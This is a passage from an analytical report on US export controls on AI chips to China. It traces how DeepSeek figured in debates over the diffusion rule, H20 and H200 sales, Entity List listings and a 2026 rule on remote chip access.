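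The lawmakers wrote that DeepSeek's model had made "extensive use" of the H20, according to the House Select Committee on China. But DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, which BIS had already restricted. The lawmakers' case would have been stronger if they had focused on inference, which the H20 does well and which DeepSeek needed to serve its millions of new users.

On the same day, Howard Lutnick said at his confirmation hearing as commerce secretary that DeepSeek ran on Nvidia chips China had found ways to get, and that this had to end. He may have been right about some of DeepSeek's chips, but not about the H800s. On 3 February, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Lutnick to urge stronger controls. In April, Gregory Allen of CSIS, who blamed gaps in the early rules for DeepSeek's access to good chips, testified at a House science committee hearing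 on the company.

These politicians all treated DeepSeek as a reason to fix the controls. Villasenor's opposite argument, that the controls might be helping Chinese AI, had much less visible support among them.

### The end of the diffusion rule

Harithas had thought the Trump administration was more likely than not to keep and expand the diffusion rule. Instead, BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it was dropping the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with paperwork and damaged relations with other countries.

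Objections from business and foreign governments are enough to explain this decision without DeepSeek. Oracle, which planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, had been publishing objections since December 2024, a month before R1's release. Governments in the middle group, including India's and Israel's, also disliked the rule.

Carnegie had warned a few days earlier that repeal would only move smuggling elsewhere. When the United States restricted chip exports to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia. If it now restricted exports to Malaysia and Thailand, smugglers might turn to India or Latin America. Carnegie wanted to keep the three groups of countries but treat more countries as allies and make it harder to buy chips without a licence.

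BIS promised a replacement but did not remove the old rule from its regulations for another 18 months, leaving companies unsure which parts still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS had to confirm that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences for advanced chips, as they had since 2023, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

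### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia said in a filing to investors that the government had cited concern that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had asked for this restriction because of DeepSeek, but that doesn't prove their letter caused it.

The administration reversed itself on H20 sales in July. Supporters argued that the sales would help make American technology the global standard and earn money that American companies could spend on developing better chips. Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA's AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025) reports that Moolenaar accepted this in principle but thought it more important to keep American chips out of China's military. He cited his committee's finding that DeepSeek had access to about 30,000 H20s.

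Moolenaar also said in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025) that the H20 was much better than anything Chinese companies were mass-producing. In his letter to Lutnick, he argued that large H20 sales would help China make more free models like R1 and win the world market with them. Harithas had feared that chip limits on other countries would spread Chinese models, whereas Moolenaar feared that chip sales to China would. Both could be right, since limiting other countries' chips could increase their demand for Chinese models, while selling chips to China could help it supply more of them.

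Moolenaar proposed allowing exports to China only of chips slightly better than the best Chinese ones, with the limit rising as China improved. Chinese companies would have little reason to switch to American chips, but they would also gain little computing power.

In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, arguing that this would support American jobs and bring in money for taxpayers. This was a far bigger concession than allowing sales of the H20, which has only a fraction of the H200's processing power. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar or weaker chips. Exporters had to certify that the chips would not be used for military purposes.

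Moolenaar again used DeepSeek to argue for caution. In *NVIDIA Products Used by DeepSeek, People's Liberation Army*, published by the House Select Committee on China, he wrote that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical support and that China's military now used DeepSeek's models. He wanted the certification rule strictly enforced, even if that stopped all H200 exports.

Few H200s seem to have reached China by mid-2026. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). But Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that Chinese companies got approval for about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips exporters had asked to send, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba.

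BIS issued these licences between December 2025 and May 2026, and the records mark them "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). If all the chips arrived, there would be more than 17 times the 50,000 that SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had access to. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

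### DeepSeek and the Entity List

The government also considered acting against DeepSeek directly. In 2025 a committee of several US agencies approved adding it to the Entity List, along with the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The account comes from Reuters, which cited two anonymous sources. China's foreign ministry responded by accusing the United States of abusing export controls, according to *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (Global Times, 2026).

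The delay probably made little difference to DeepSeek's legal access to advanced chips, because every company headquartered in China already needed a licence for them. A listing could have restricted its access to other American goods and software. The episode is better evidence of the administration's priorities, because it put relations with China first even though officials had judged DeepSeek a security risk.

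### The Nvidia affair and the remote-access rule

US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplied American computing power to Chinese customers.

According to reports that Rhodium summarises, the Commerce Department paused the Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS. The department also put off adding Megaspeed to the Entity List for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted it to act. It added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations on 23 November. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records of the investigation.

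On 16 November, the week after Huang resigned, BIS issued the rule on remote access to chips. BIS said it wanted to stop companies from getting around existing controls by renting chips in third countries, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million points of total processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work between data centres that function as one. Operators already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

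The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but usually not when the buyer is American. Brazil's inclusion suggests that Carnegie was right to expect the problem to spread to Latin America.

The same document formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including its controls on model weights. Like the diffusion rule, the new rule restricts chips in third countries to keep China from using them, and it favours American cloud companies. It is much narrower because it has no national caps, but its threshold is lower where Chinese customers are involved. V3's 2,048 H800s would be nearly three times the new threshold, whereas the diffusion rule would have let a company in Malaysia buy almost that many H800s without a licence.

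The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported in August that officials were preparing the remote-access rule, and Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* called the plan a "cut-down AI diffusion rule". The scandal therefore did not create the rule, though it may have affected the timing. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule the latest sign of the scandal's influence on policy.

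BIS also seems not to have written its own rule. Rhodium says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen that happen before.

Bessent said later in November that no more restrictions on older Nvidia chips were necessary, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). A government that allows H200 sales can still have a reason to restrict rentals, because Chinese companies could rent newer chips abroad than they could buy at home.

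Rhodium estimates that if Trump lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers, America's lead in total computing power would peak at seven to one in 2027 and fall to between five and three to one by 2030. If he instead enforces the new rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, the lead in 2027 would be twelve to one instead of six to one. By 2030 it could be between five and seventeen to one, depending mostly on how many chips China can make itself. Rhodium expects a muddled policy somewhere between the two.

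### Did PIIE influence these decisions?

No available evidence shows that the DeepSeek argument influenced US decisions on chip exports. Journalists have quoted Martin Chorzempa on export controls, but that is weak evidence that officials acted on his views. He made his latest comments on 3 December 2026, two weeks after the remote-access rule took effect, so they can't have shaped it.

In 2023 he warned that chip controls were hurting South Korea, and in 2025 BIS gave a similar reason, damage to foreign relations, for dropping the diffusion rule. But the affected governments were making that complaint themselves, so BIS could easily have reached the same view without reading him. Allen's testimony is a clearer case of a think-tank scholar taking part in the DeepSeek debate in Congress, but it doesn't show that Allen changed any decision either.
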